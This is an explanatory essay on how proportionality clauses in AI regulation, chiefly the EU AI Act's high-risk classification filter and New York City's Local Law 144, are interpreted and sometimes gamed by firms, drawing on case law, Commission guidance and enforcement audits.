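# How proportionality clauses in AI rules are interpreted, contested and gamed

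## What proportionality clauses are

A proportionality clause is a provision that scales a duty, a classification or a penalty to risk, size or purpose and leaves the exact measure to someone's judgement. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains many of them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording, with the July 2026 changes marked, and this wording includes both fixed and scaled duties. A company that sells a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It must also provide for human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". An inspector can check the first duty by confirming how long the logs were kept, but checking the second requires judging how dangerous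 the system is, which the company will already have done for itself.

### Four meanings of one word

Lawyers and regulators use "proportionality" to mean a limit on what the state may impose, duties that grow with risk, lighter duties for smaller firms, or penalties that match the offence. People arguing about AI rules often shift from one meaning to another.

Proportionality's oldest role in EU law is to limit the state. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, the content and form of EU action may not go beyond what the treaties' aims require. Judges had been using the idea long before that provision existed. According to *Principle of Proportionality*, an entry in the Max-EuP encyclopedia, it became important in the review of EU measures from 1970 onwards, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed it as a general principle of law in 1989, in a case about financial charges on businesses.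 Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain the three steps of the proportionality test in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it effectively contributes to a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning that no gentler measure would work equally well; and balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

The classic case began in 1988, when the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned the use of certain hormones in livestock farming. A trade federation called Fedesa and several drug companies challenged the ban in the English High Court, which referred the matter to the EU court. Their arguments followed the three steps almost exactly. They argued that the ban was unsuitable, because nobody could apply it in practice and it would create a black market; unnecessary, because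 information and advice would calm consumers; and unbalanced, because traders would lose a great deal of money for little public gain.

The challengers lost on every point. In *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), the Court of Justice of the European Communities stated the proportionality test in full. It then held that, because the Council had to make political choices in agricultural policy, the court would strike down a measure in that area only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". The judges found that there were other ways of detecting the hormones, that a partial ban would have needed costly controls of doubtful effect, and that labelling would not have removed the barriers to trade. They also held that the aims were important enough to justify "even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders".

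The proportionality test protects firms from regulators, but only weakly where the regulator has wide discretion. Mougan and colleagues note that regulators also have some leeway when a decision depends on a complex technical assessment that a court could not easily repeat. A company can invoke the test against a demand for AI testing that it thinks is excessive, but a court is likely to be slow to second-guess the experts.

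A clause that scales a duty to risk applies to the firm and can raise or lower what it must do. Under the oversight duty, if a ranking tool only orders applications that a recruiter then reads in full, a clear display and an override button may be enough. If the same tool rejects people whose applications nobody opens, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name) must do much more, and cannot object that this would be burdensome. Article 14 of the Act uses proportionality in both senses. Its requirement that oversight be "commensurate" with risk can add to a firm's burden, while an exception two paragraphs later removes one. When a system identifies people by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or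 national law considers this requirement "disproportionate".

Scaling to risk also requires an estimate of how large the risk is. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the probability depends on what counts as the event. Suppose that a chatbot harms a user once in a million conversations and holds three million conversations a year. The probability of harm is one in a million per conversation, but the probability that the chatbot harms at least one person during the year is about 95 per cent, if the conversations are independent. Both figures are correct, so a provider who may choose between them has an incentive to use the lower one.

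Proportionality can also depend on a provider's size. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and record-keeping. How the provider does so must be "proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation", but providers of every size must keep to the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. A firm of twenty people may therefore have a thinner manual than a firm of twenty thousand, but its product must be just as safe, because an applicant whom a bad ranking tool turns away is no better off because the tool's maker is small. The Act's other reliefs for small firms, such as a simplified documentation form, raise the same tension between lighter duties and equal protection.

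The rule on penalties comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its Article 49(3), which *The Need For Proportionality* quotes, forbids courts to punish a crime more harshly than it deserves. The article covers criminal offences, and whether a regulator's fine counts as criminal is a separate legal question. AI rules also build proportionality into the fines directly, through caps that vary with the offence and the size of the firm.

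### The usual wording

Few of these clauses contain the word "proportionate". The AI Act alone has at least half a dozen ways of leaving the measure open.

| Wording | A clause that uses it | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Commensurate | Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks" (Article 14(3)) | How closely people must watch the system, and with what power to stop it |
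| Appropriate | A system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" (Article 15(1)) | Which errors count, and how many are too many |
| Reasonable | Image generators need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against sexual images of real people without their consent (Article 5(1a)) | How hard the safeguards must be to get round |
| Acceptable | The residual risk, which is left after protective measures, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable" (Article 9(5)) | The level, and the judge |
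| As far as technically feasible | Providers must design out the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible" (Article 9(5)) | Whether "feasible" takes account of cost |
| Proportionate | Quality management must be "proportionate to the size" of the provider (Article 17(2)) | What a small firm may leave out |

The words are not fully interchangeable. "Acceptable" appears in the passive voice, without saying who decides what is acceptable. "Appropriate" is usually judged against the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider can therefore narrow what counts as appropriate by describing its product narrowly. The drafters saw this problem and also required providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when managing risks, however they describe the product.

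"Reasonable" matters most of all, because in the clause on sexual images it can determine whether a product is legal. An image generator built to make such images is banned whatever its safeguards, but one built for another purpose that produces them foreseeably and reproducibly, without significant technical modification, is banned only if its safeguards are not reasonable and adequate.

Some clauses combine a fixed rule with a proportionality standard. The logging duty, for example, requires providers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", with a minimum of six months. A provider can dispute whether it must keep logs for longer than that, but it cannot keep them for less. Article 18 instead sets a fixed period, requiring providers to keep their technical documentation at the authorities' disposal for ten years after the system goes on the market.

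### Rules and standards

Legal theorists describe the choice between these techniques as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court or regulator decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody has done.

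Who pays to work out the right level of care depends on when it is decided. With a rule, the regulator pays once, in advance. With a standard, every firm pays to predict what the authority will want, and the authority pays again in each dispute. Suppose a thousand providers each spend €20,000 finding out what "appropriate" accuracy means for their product. That is €20 million, and if a regulator could have settled the matter for €2 million, the standard saved public money at a much greater cost to firms. But if the products differ so much that no single figure suits them, the €2 million buys a bad rule. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours rules for conduct that recurs often and in much the same form, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

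His analysis assumed that firms' costs were public knowledge. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) dropped that assumption. If only the firm knows what a safeguard would cost it, a standard has an advantage, because the regulator can watch what firms do and infer what they can afford. This works well when there are many small firms, because no single firm can change what the regulator infers overall.

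A large firm can change what a standard ends up requiring of it. One model illustrates this with the capital that a bank must hold. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a higher capital buffer is worth 10 to the public and costs the bank 6 if built up from the start but 11 if added later. If the regulator announces a rule in advance, the bank pays 6 and the public gains 10. Under a standard, the bank moves first and keeps its capital low, so the regulator must decide whether to force a correction that costs 11 in order to gain 10. A sensible regulator won't, and the bank knows this. The model assumes perfect enforcement of rules and a single requirement for all firms in a category, which is far from how AI regulation works. Still, the sequence fits software fairly well, because a developer ships a product, customers come to depend on it, and the demand for a redesign arrives when redesign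 is most expensive.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give the best-known argument for regulating the most advanced AI models by standards. They argue that the risks are not yet well understood, safety practices are young, and a detailed rule would soon be out of date or encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with high-level principles and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. People who quote this advice tend to leave out its conditions. Regulators and third parties must closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and governments must urgently build the capacity to do so, because developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Without that oversight, the argument for principles is much weaker.

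The AI Act tries a middle way. European standards bodies are writing technical norms, known as harmonised standards, and a firm that follows them is legally presumed to comply. In principle, this moves the work of specifying what the Act requires back to a central body. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that much of this work will move, at least for accuracy, because the standards will probably prescribe how to select, measure and document accuracy but leave the decisive choices to providers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies. Vagueness is already a common complaint in software compliance generally. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports a literature survey by Kosenkov and colleagues in which 255 studies described some challenge in complying with regulation, and 96 of them named the abstractness of the rules.

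### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives the usual categories of prohibited practices, high-risk systems (which carry most of the duties) and limited-risk systems (which carry transparency duties). Everything else is free of mandatory requirements. Gasiola and colleagues leave out limited risk because legal scholars dispute whether it is a separate level. The dispute matters little here, because costs rise most when a system enters the high-risk class.

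A system enters that class if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law. It also enters if it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment. A provider can use the filter in Article 6(3) to take a system with a listed use out of the class by declaring that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues infer that providers have a reason to aim for a lower class, because higher classes carry more duties.

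No public authority approves a high-risk system before sale. As *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains, the Act follows EU product-safety law, under which the provider has its system assessed, declares that it meets the requirements and affixes the CE mark. For most uses on the list, the provider does the assessment itself. In other cases, a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation, does it.

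Supervision comes afterwards, mostly from national governments. In each member state, a market surveillance authority checks that AI systems comply with the Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor does this for the EU's own institutions. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which developers build into other products. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and those with the most advanced models must evaluate "systemic risks", large-scale harms that can spread from such models through the economy and society.

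The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed use and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Of the clauses in the table above, only the one on sexual images already binds anyone. No authority has yet had occasion to tell a provider that its oversight was not commensurate or its residual risk not acceptable, so most evidence on how such clauses work in practice has to come from elsewhere.

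### Company frameworks and financial supervisors

One of those places is the voluntary commitments of AI developers. Schuett and colleagues trace the start of these to 2023, when several leading developers made safety commitments to the White House; more followed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Many developers now publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities in a model to the safeguards the company promises to apply. These frameworks contain scaled wording much like the Act's, but the company writes the clause, applies it and can rewrite it.

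Financial supervisors have far more practice with proportionality, because banks relied on statistical models for lending and trading long before anyone drafted an AI law. Supervisors worry about model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. They scale their demands to a model's materiality, which is how much depends on it and for what purpose. In the United States they also consider the size and risk of the bank, a practice called tailoring. The AI Act partly defers to this tradition. A bank that complies with EU financial rules on internal governance has met most of the Act's quality management duty, except the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

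### Who judges, and when

The wording of a proportionality clause settles so little that the procedure around it matters more, including who judges first, who can overrule that judgement, on what evidence, and when. The answers can differ sharply within a single law. The provider of a high-risk system makes the first judgement about how the system is overseen, before selling it. A market surveillance authority can disagree later, working largely from technical documentation that the provider wrote and logs that the provider kept. By contrast, police who want to use live facial recognition in a public place need a judge or an independent authority to find beforehand that the use is necessary and proportionate, on "objective evidence or clear indications". In an emergency the police may start without permission, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop at once and delete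 the data.

A provider that judges first has the most discretion over evidence. Gasiola and colleagues describe a provider that estimates the probability of harm only from the harms it has recorded. If it has recorded none, it puts both the probability and the risk at zero. This gives the provider an incentive to collect as little data as possible.

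## How the EU AI Act decides which systems are high-risk

A provider must decide whether the high-risk duties apply to its system before it can ask how much oversight or accuracy is "appropriate". It makes this decision alone, before the system reaches the market, following the procedure in Article 6 of the AI Act. The result matters more than how any single duty is interpreted, because a system that is not high-risk needs no risk management, logs or human oversight under the Act.

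The fullest guide to the procedure is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, expected the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still matter, because Article 80 requires an authority that doubts a provider's use of the filter to evaluate the system on the basis of Article 6(3) "and the Commission guidelines".

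### Two routes into the class

An AI system can be high-risk as a regulated product or part of one, or because of how it is used. The product route covers AI systems that are products or safety components of products, but only if one of the laws in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, requires an outside assessment. Since July 2026, an assessment that covers only risks other than those to health and safety no longer counts, so a toy whose only outside test is for radio interference does not qualify by this route.

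The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a closed list of uses, so a system is not high-risk merely because it operates in one of them. The Commission can change the lists only by a formal legal act and under set conditions. In employment, one listed use is recruitment or selection, which includes targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

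Only a system's intended purpose counts at this stage, and small differences can decide whether it is on the list. The list covers credit scoring of natural persons, so software that scores companies from their balance sheets is outside it. According to the European Commission, such software stays outside even when it assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan. A tool that helps a jobseeker rewrite a CV is also outside, because the employer has no control over it, but an employment agency's tool for matching jobseekers to vacancies is inside. A provider's first chance to avoid the high-risk class therefore comes before any exemption, when it can argue that its product's purpose is not on the list.

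### The filter

A provider whose system has a listed use can still use the filter in Article 6(3), but it must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The filter is not available on the product route. The table gives the conditions, with examples from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | What can pass | What cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing scanned visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
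| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging errors or contradictions in finished work | Putting a substantially different solution in its place |
| Detecting decision patterns or deviations from them | Comparing officials' finished eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing an outcome on a live case |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

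The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. It stresses that the legislators wrote "improve" rather than "review", so a system that improves finished work may make it clearer but may not alter anybody's rights or economic position. The condition on decision patterns is the most permissive, because the system's comparison may lead a person to reopen and replace an assessment. But someone must already have completed that assessment, and the system may only compare it with past decisions. A person must then review the case properly, weighing the system's finding together with everything the first assessor considered, rather than merely clicking "accept".

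A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, whichever of the four conditions it meets. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting how well they will do a job is. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that audits past hiring decisions for bias using anonymised data can pass the filter. In another, a tool that looks for deviations in hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics cannot, because it profiles the recruiters.

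A provider that relies on the filter must document its assessment before sale. The Commission expects the file to cover the intended purpose, why the use is on the list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, a duty the Commission tried to abolish in 2025.

### Whether "significant risk" is a test of its own

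Article 6(3) opens with a general rule that a system with a listed use is not high-risk where it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The next sentence applies this rule "where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". The European Commission concludes from this that there is "no separate or independent assessment" of risk besides the four conditions.

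If that is right, a provider cannot leave the high-risk class by proving low risk in some other way, such as by testing its ranking tool on 50,000 old applications and finding no group at a disadvantage. The wording leaves a little room for such evidence, since "shall apply where" is not the same as "shall apply only where". But Article 6(6) almost rules it out. It empowers the Commission to add conditions when there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems with listed uses pose no significant risk, and this power would be unnecessary if each provider could rely on the general statement directly. Article 80 supports the same reading, because it directs authorities to the conditions and mentions no wider test.

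The claim would also mean that meeting a condition is always enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, whatever the risk. The grammar of Article 6(3) favours this reading, but the Commission does not stick to it. In the same paragraph it adds that the conditions must be read in light of the rule about not materially influencing decisions. Shortly afterwards it says the filter does not cover systems that meet a condition but belong to a larger arrangement that does materially influence decisions. For recruitment tools, it says that examining the effect on candidates' careers and the risk of discrimination is "key". The Commission therefore still considers risk when it interprets the conditions, and can keep a system in the class on that basis even if it meets one, but low risk alone cannot exempt a system that meets none.

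The Commission's reading is a good defence against one kind of gaming. A provider gains nothing by collecting no data on harm and then estimating its risk at zero, because the filter doesn't depend on the probability or severity of harm. But this also makes the classification blunt, since a tool that ranks ten applicants for a Saturday job in a bakery falls into the same class as one that ranks graduate applicants for a multinational.

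### Arguing the risk down

The easiest way for a provider to argue that its system is not high-risk is to forbid high-risk uses in the terms of service. The European Commission does not accept this argument if the provider's examples, sales material or product positioning promote those uses. A provider must describe any limit clearly and concretely, and keep to it in every document. If materials present a general-purpose assistant as fit for everything, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

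A provider could challenge that final step. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose, so the Commission seems to have applied foreseeability to the wrong concept. The Commission has a stronger argument in the definition of intended purpose, which covers promotional material and statements as well as instructions, so a provider that advertises a use has specified it even if the small print excludes it.

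A provider can keep a system out of the high-risk category by excluding the listed uses concretely and consistently, because the system then has no listed purpose. However, under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. An employer with thirty staff who uses a general chatbot to rank CVs, against its terms, could become responsible for the technical documentation that the chatbot's maker avoided.

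Another argument for treating a system as not high-risk is that a human makes the decision. The European Commission replies that human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the use is on the list. It can matter under the filter, but only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement of finished work. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that same oversight exempted them. The Commission gives the example of a background-check tool that sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk. A person is supposed to review each file, but in high-volume hiring a recruiter may drop the "high risk" applicants before anyone opens their files.

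A subtler method is to split a product into modules that each do something small enough to fit a filter condition but together select people. Where the modules' combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system and disregards the exemptions that each could claim alone. It does the same for agentic systems, in which several AI components act in linked steps. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed the outputs that influence the decision. This is clear when one company sells all the modules, but when an employer connects modules from three companies, somebody still has to count as the provider of the whole system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain.

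In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus added an exclusion to the product route. Under Article 6(1a), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control are not safety components. A manufacturer might therefore be tempted to call a safety function "optimisation", but under Article 6(1b) a system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. For example, if software that groups lift calls to shorten waiting times fails, people wait longer. If the same software controls how fast the doors close, a fault can injure someone, so it is a safety component whatever the manufacturer calls it.

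Harder cases depend on how far to trace the consequences of a failure. If a program meant to schedule lift maintenance efficiently fails, it endangers nobody that day, but it may do so after a year of missed brake inspections. Article 6(1b) sets no limit on how remote the danger may be, and the manufacturer makes the first judgement. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, in the Commission's draft, only the AI Act's own definition of a safety component counts, so the manufacturer cannot choose a more convenient one from another product law. The new paragraphs apply "for the purposes of this Regulation", so they also affect critical infrastructure, where Annex III lists systems that serve as safety components.

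Providers can also argue that a system predates the rules, which the Act allows. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. For listed uses, that date is now 2 December 2027. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) puts the postponement at sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for products. One reason for it was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026. The delay gave providers sixteen more months to sell systems for listed uses that may never have to meet the high-risk duties.

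The exemption ends when a system undergoes a "significant" change of design. A recital in the Act equates this with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system sold before the rules applied never had such an assessment, so the first part of this definition has nothing to refer to. A provider that retrains its ranking tool every quarter will presumably call this routine maintenance. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes, but older systems used by private employers have no such deadline.

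### A recruitment tool in four versions

A provider might extend one recruitment tool year by year. The first version reads each application and files it under the vacancy that the applicant named. Because the tool works on job applications, the provider should assume that its use is on the list. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a general overview page, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use. The Commission's draft guidelines draw a finer distinction and exempt a comparable tool, which sorts school applications by the grade applied for, as a narrow procedural task. The recruitment tool handles personal data but evaluates nobody, so it does no profiling. The provider writes its assessment, registers the tool and has none of the high-risk duties.

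In the second version, the tool also flags duplicates. The Act's recitals name duplicate detection as a procedural task, so the exemption holds as long as the tool does only that. In its visa example, the European Commission refers to exact duplicates and rules out systems that hide documents. If the tool merges two applicants named Anna Nowak and shows the recruiter one file, it hides a candidate. If it marks anyone who has applied five times as a nuisance, it is evaluating people. Either function would put the exemption at risk, though the provider might see it as a minor update.

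The third version ranks candidates by predicted suitability and meets none of the conditions for exemption. A ranking contains a value judgement, so the task is no longer narrowly procedural. It evaluates individual cases, so it is not preparatory. No person has yet finished an assessment that the tool could improve or compare. It also profiles candidates, which would make it high-risk even if it met one of the conditions. Letting a recruiter override the ranking does not exempt it, since the Commission's lead example of a high-risk recruitment tool also includes such a recruiter. Listing applications by date of receipt would be different, because the order would not reflect any judgement of the applicants.

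The provider may split the product into one module that files applications and flags duplicates and another that ranks them. If the filing module feeds the ranking module, the two are one high-risk system and the filing module loses its exemption. If the filing module is also sold on its own and passes nothing to the ranking module, it can stay exempt, while the ranking module remains subject to the high-risk duties. If one module instead turns each CV into a competence profile and another sorts by the competence the recruiter selects, the split does not avoid high-risk classification, because the Commission treats competence profiles that shortlisting depends on as part of the high-risk use.

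The boundary is least settled for search. The Commission exempts a system that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but classifies as high-risk a sourcing tool in which recruiters enter years of experience and skills and receive a shortlist. Yet a recruiter who types the same criteria into the exempt database also gets a shorter list. Perhaps a plain search differs because it returns the records that contain a term, while the sourcing tool determines which candidates match. The Commission does not draw the line in those words, and many search functions now do some of both. The Commission also needs to correct the database example, which it calls a narrow procedural task while citing the lettered point for the preparatory-task condition.

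### Firms that cannot tell

Doubt of this kind was common before the Act was final. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft law. It classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40 per cent. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent across the market. The sample was not random, and the study predates the final wording of the filter and the Commission's examples, so it is weak evidence of how many firms would be unable to classify their systems today.

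The draft guidelines should settle many borderline cases, though not always as firms had hoped. Secure Privacy aimed its commentary at compliance teams that had treated a system as exempt because it only ranks or filters material and leaves the decision to a person. On the Commission's reading, that reasoning does not exempt a ranking tool used in hiring. A provider that is still unsure can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or a market surveillance authority, although asking the authority draws its attention to the system.

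### The register and the review

In November 2025, the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal called for deleting the duty to register exempted systems. Providers would still have had to document their assessments and hand them over on request. The Commission argued that registration put a disproportionate burden on systems it did not consider high-risk. Industry was pressing for much broader relief at the time. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reports that more than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules.

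Data protection authorities and digital-rights groups opposed deleting the duty. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that deletion would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption without good reason. The rights groups saw the entry as the only public sign that a company had claimed the exemption. Without it, a rejected applicant or a journalist would not know there was a classification to question.

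Cost was a weak argument for deleting the entry. The 2024 version had nine points, including contact details, the product's name and purpose, the condition relied on and a short summary of the grounds. A provider that has written its assessment already has nearly all of this information. Exposure is the more serious drawback for providers, but also the reason others would want the register, because authorities, competitors and critics can use an entry to see where to look.

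The legislators kept the registration duty in Article 49(2) but shortened the entry. Even the longer entry gave the public only a summary, because the provider keeps the assessment itself until an authority asks for it. The public cannot see entries for police, migration and border systems, which go into a closed section of the database and omit the condition and the grounds.

Authorities may also use the register to choose which systems to check under Article 80. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a provider has misapplied the filter must evaluate the system. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline it sets. The provider faces a fine under Article 80 if it misses that deadline or misclassified the system to circumvent the rules, but not if it made an honest mistake and complies in time.

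This leniency is fair to confused providers, but it also gives others a reason to wait. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that full compliance costs €200,000 and that authorities review one exempted system in twenty. A provider with a weak but arguable case pays €200,000 if it classifies its system as high-risk now. If it claims the filter and a review leads only to an order to comply, its expected cost is €10,000. The risk of a fine raises that figure only if the authority can prove that the provider intended to circumvent the rules, and the provider writes most of the documents that would show this intent. Withdrawing a product from customers mid-contract would also be expensive, and that may deter providers more than the fine does.

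The AI Office, rather than a national authority, is sometimes the reviewer. Since the Omnibus, it alone has supervised most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and all systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A national authority that suspects the provider of such a system must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

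Registration and Article 80 both depend on whether the provider used the filter. A provider that concludes that its product's purpose is not on the list, or that its component only optimises, registers nothing, and Article 80 does not cover the product. An authority would have to proceed under Article 79 instead, which requires sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk. A provider that wants to avoid attention is therefore safer describing its product narrowly than openly claiming the exemption.

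## What happened when organisations classified their own systems

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so no provider has yet used the filter in Article 6(3) under threat of enforcement. Other governments already let organisations classify their own systems. New York City leaves employers to decide whether its hiring law covers their software, Canada's federal departments score their own decision systems, and US federal agencies decide which of their AI uses are "high-impact". The Canadian and US federal schemes bind public bodies, which have no product to sell but still gain from a lower classification when they have a deadline and too few staff.

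### New York City: employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or assess staff for promotion. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software counts as such a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". This proportionality clause ties the duties to how much the software influences the decision, and the employer is the first to apply it.

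The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed the phrase in its 2023 rules. Software now counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors. A score that makes up 30 per cent of a hiring decision substantially assists it in ordinary English, but not under the rules if the interview makes up 40 per cent. An employer that splits the weight equally between score and interview is also outside the law, since neither outweighs the other. An employer could run two scoring tools at 30 per cent each, leave 40 per cent to the interview, and argue that the law covers neither tool, although together they make up 60 per cent of the decision.

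Whether an employer needs an audit also depends on which decision it has in mind. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants, a recruiter interviews the top 20, and the interviews settle who gets the job. If the relevant decision is the hire, the interview outweighs the score and the employer has no obligations. If it is the shortlist, the recruiter relied on the score alone and the employer needs an audit. The law expressly covers screening, so the shortlist seems the better reading, but an employer that prefers the other one does not have to tell anybody.

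In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. These low figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer that posts nothing may use no such software, may use it but give it too little weight to count, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a condition the study calls "null compliance". *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over coverage as "unfettered" and cites a separate count by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

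Almost every published audit that Wright and colleagues collected reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio, which auditors must report, is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases treats anything lower as a warning. The tools may be fair, or employers with low ratios may not have published them. An employer whose audit shows 0.6 can drop the tool, or reconsider how much weight it gives the score and conclude that it never had to publish. The study could not tell these explanations apart, though it suggested that employers' discretion might account for the pattern.

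An employer that accepts that the rules apply still has some latitude. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) found that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What the state auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had largely not used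 the formal workbook it had written for such checks, or the city's technology office, which it could have consulted.

This is the clearest measurement of error in any of the three regimes, but it does not measure the error that matters most here, which is how many firms published nothing when they should have. The department took its 32 companies from Cornell University's and the American Civil Liberties Union's published lists of firms with bias audits, so every company in the sample had already accepted that the law applied to it. The 17 problems suggest that firms which classified themselves honestly often did the audit badly, although the comptroller called the violations only potential.

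The city relied on complaints to find those firms, and hardly anyone complained. The comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline by calling it with complaints about hiring tools, and according to DLA Piper 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the breach. Even a working helpline would have missed most cases, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored their applications, and only employers that have decided the law covers them send the notice that would reveal it.

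The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, a weak defence because it had seldom looked for violations. It cited limited resources, accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and stronger reviews of bias audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to build a process for finding violations without them. It also did not commit to fully investigating the potential violations that the auditors had found.

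Little has changed in the law since. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-minded legal group, still listed the comptroller's findings among the main developments for employers to watch. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The comptroller has also found a similar weakness in the city's own use of AI. According to City & State (2026), city agencies decide for themselves which AI tools to report, and some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary.

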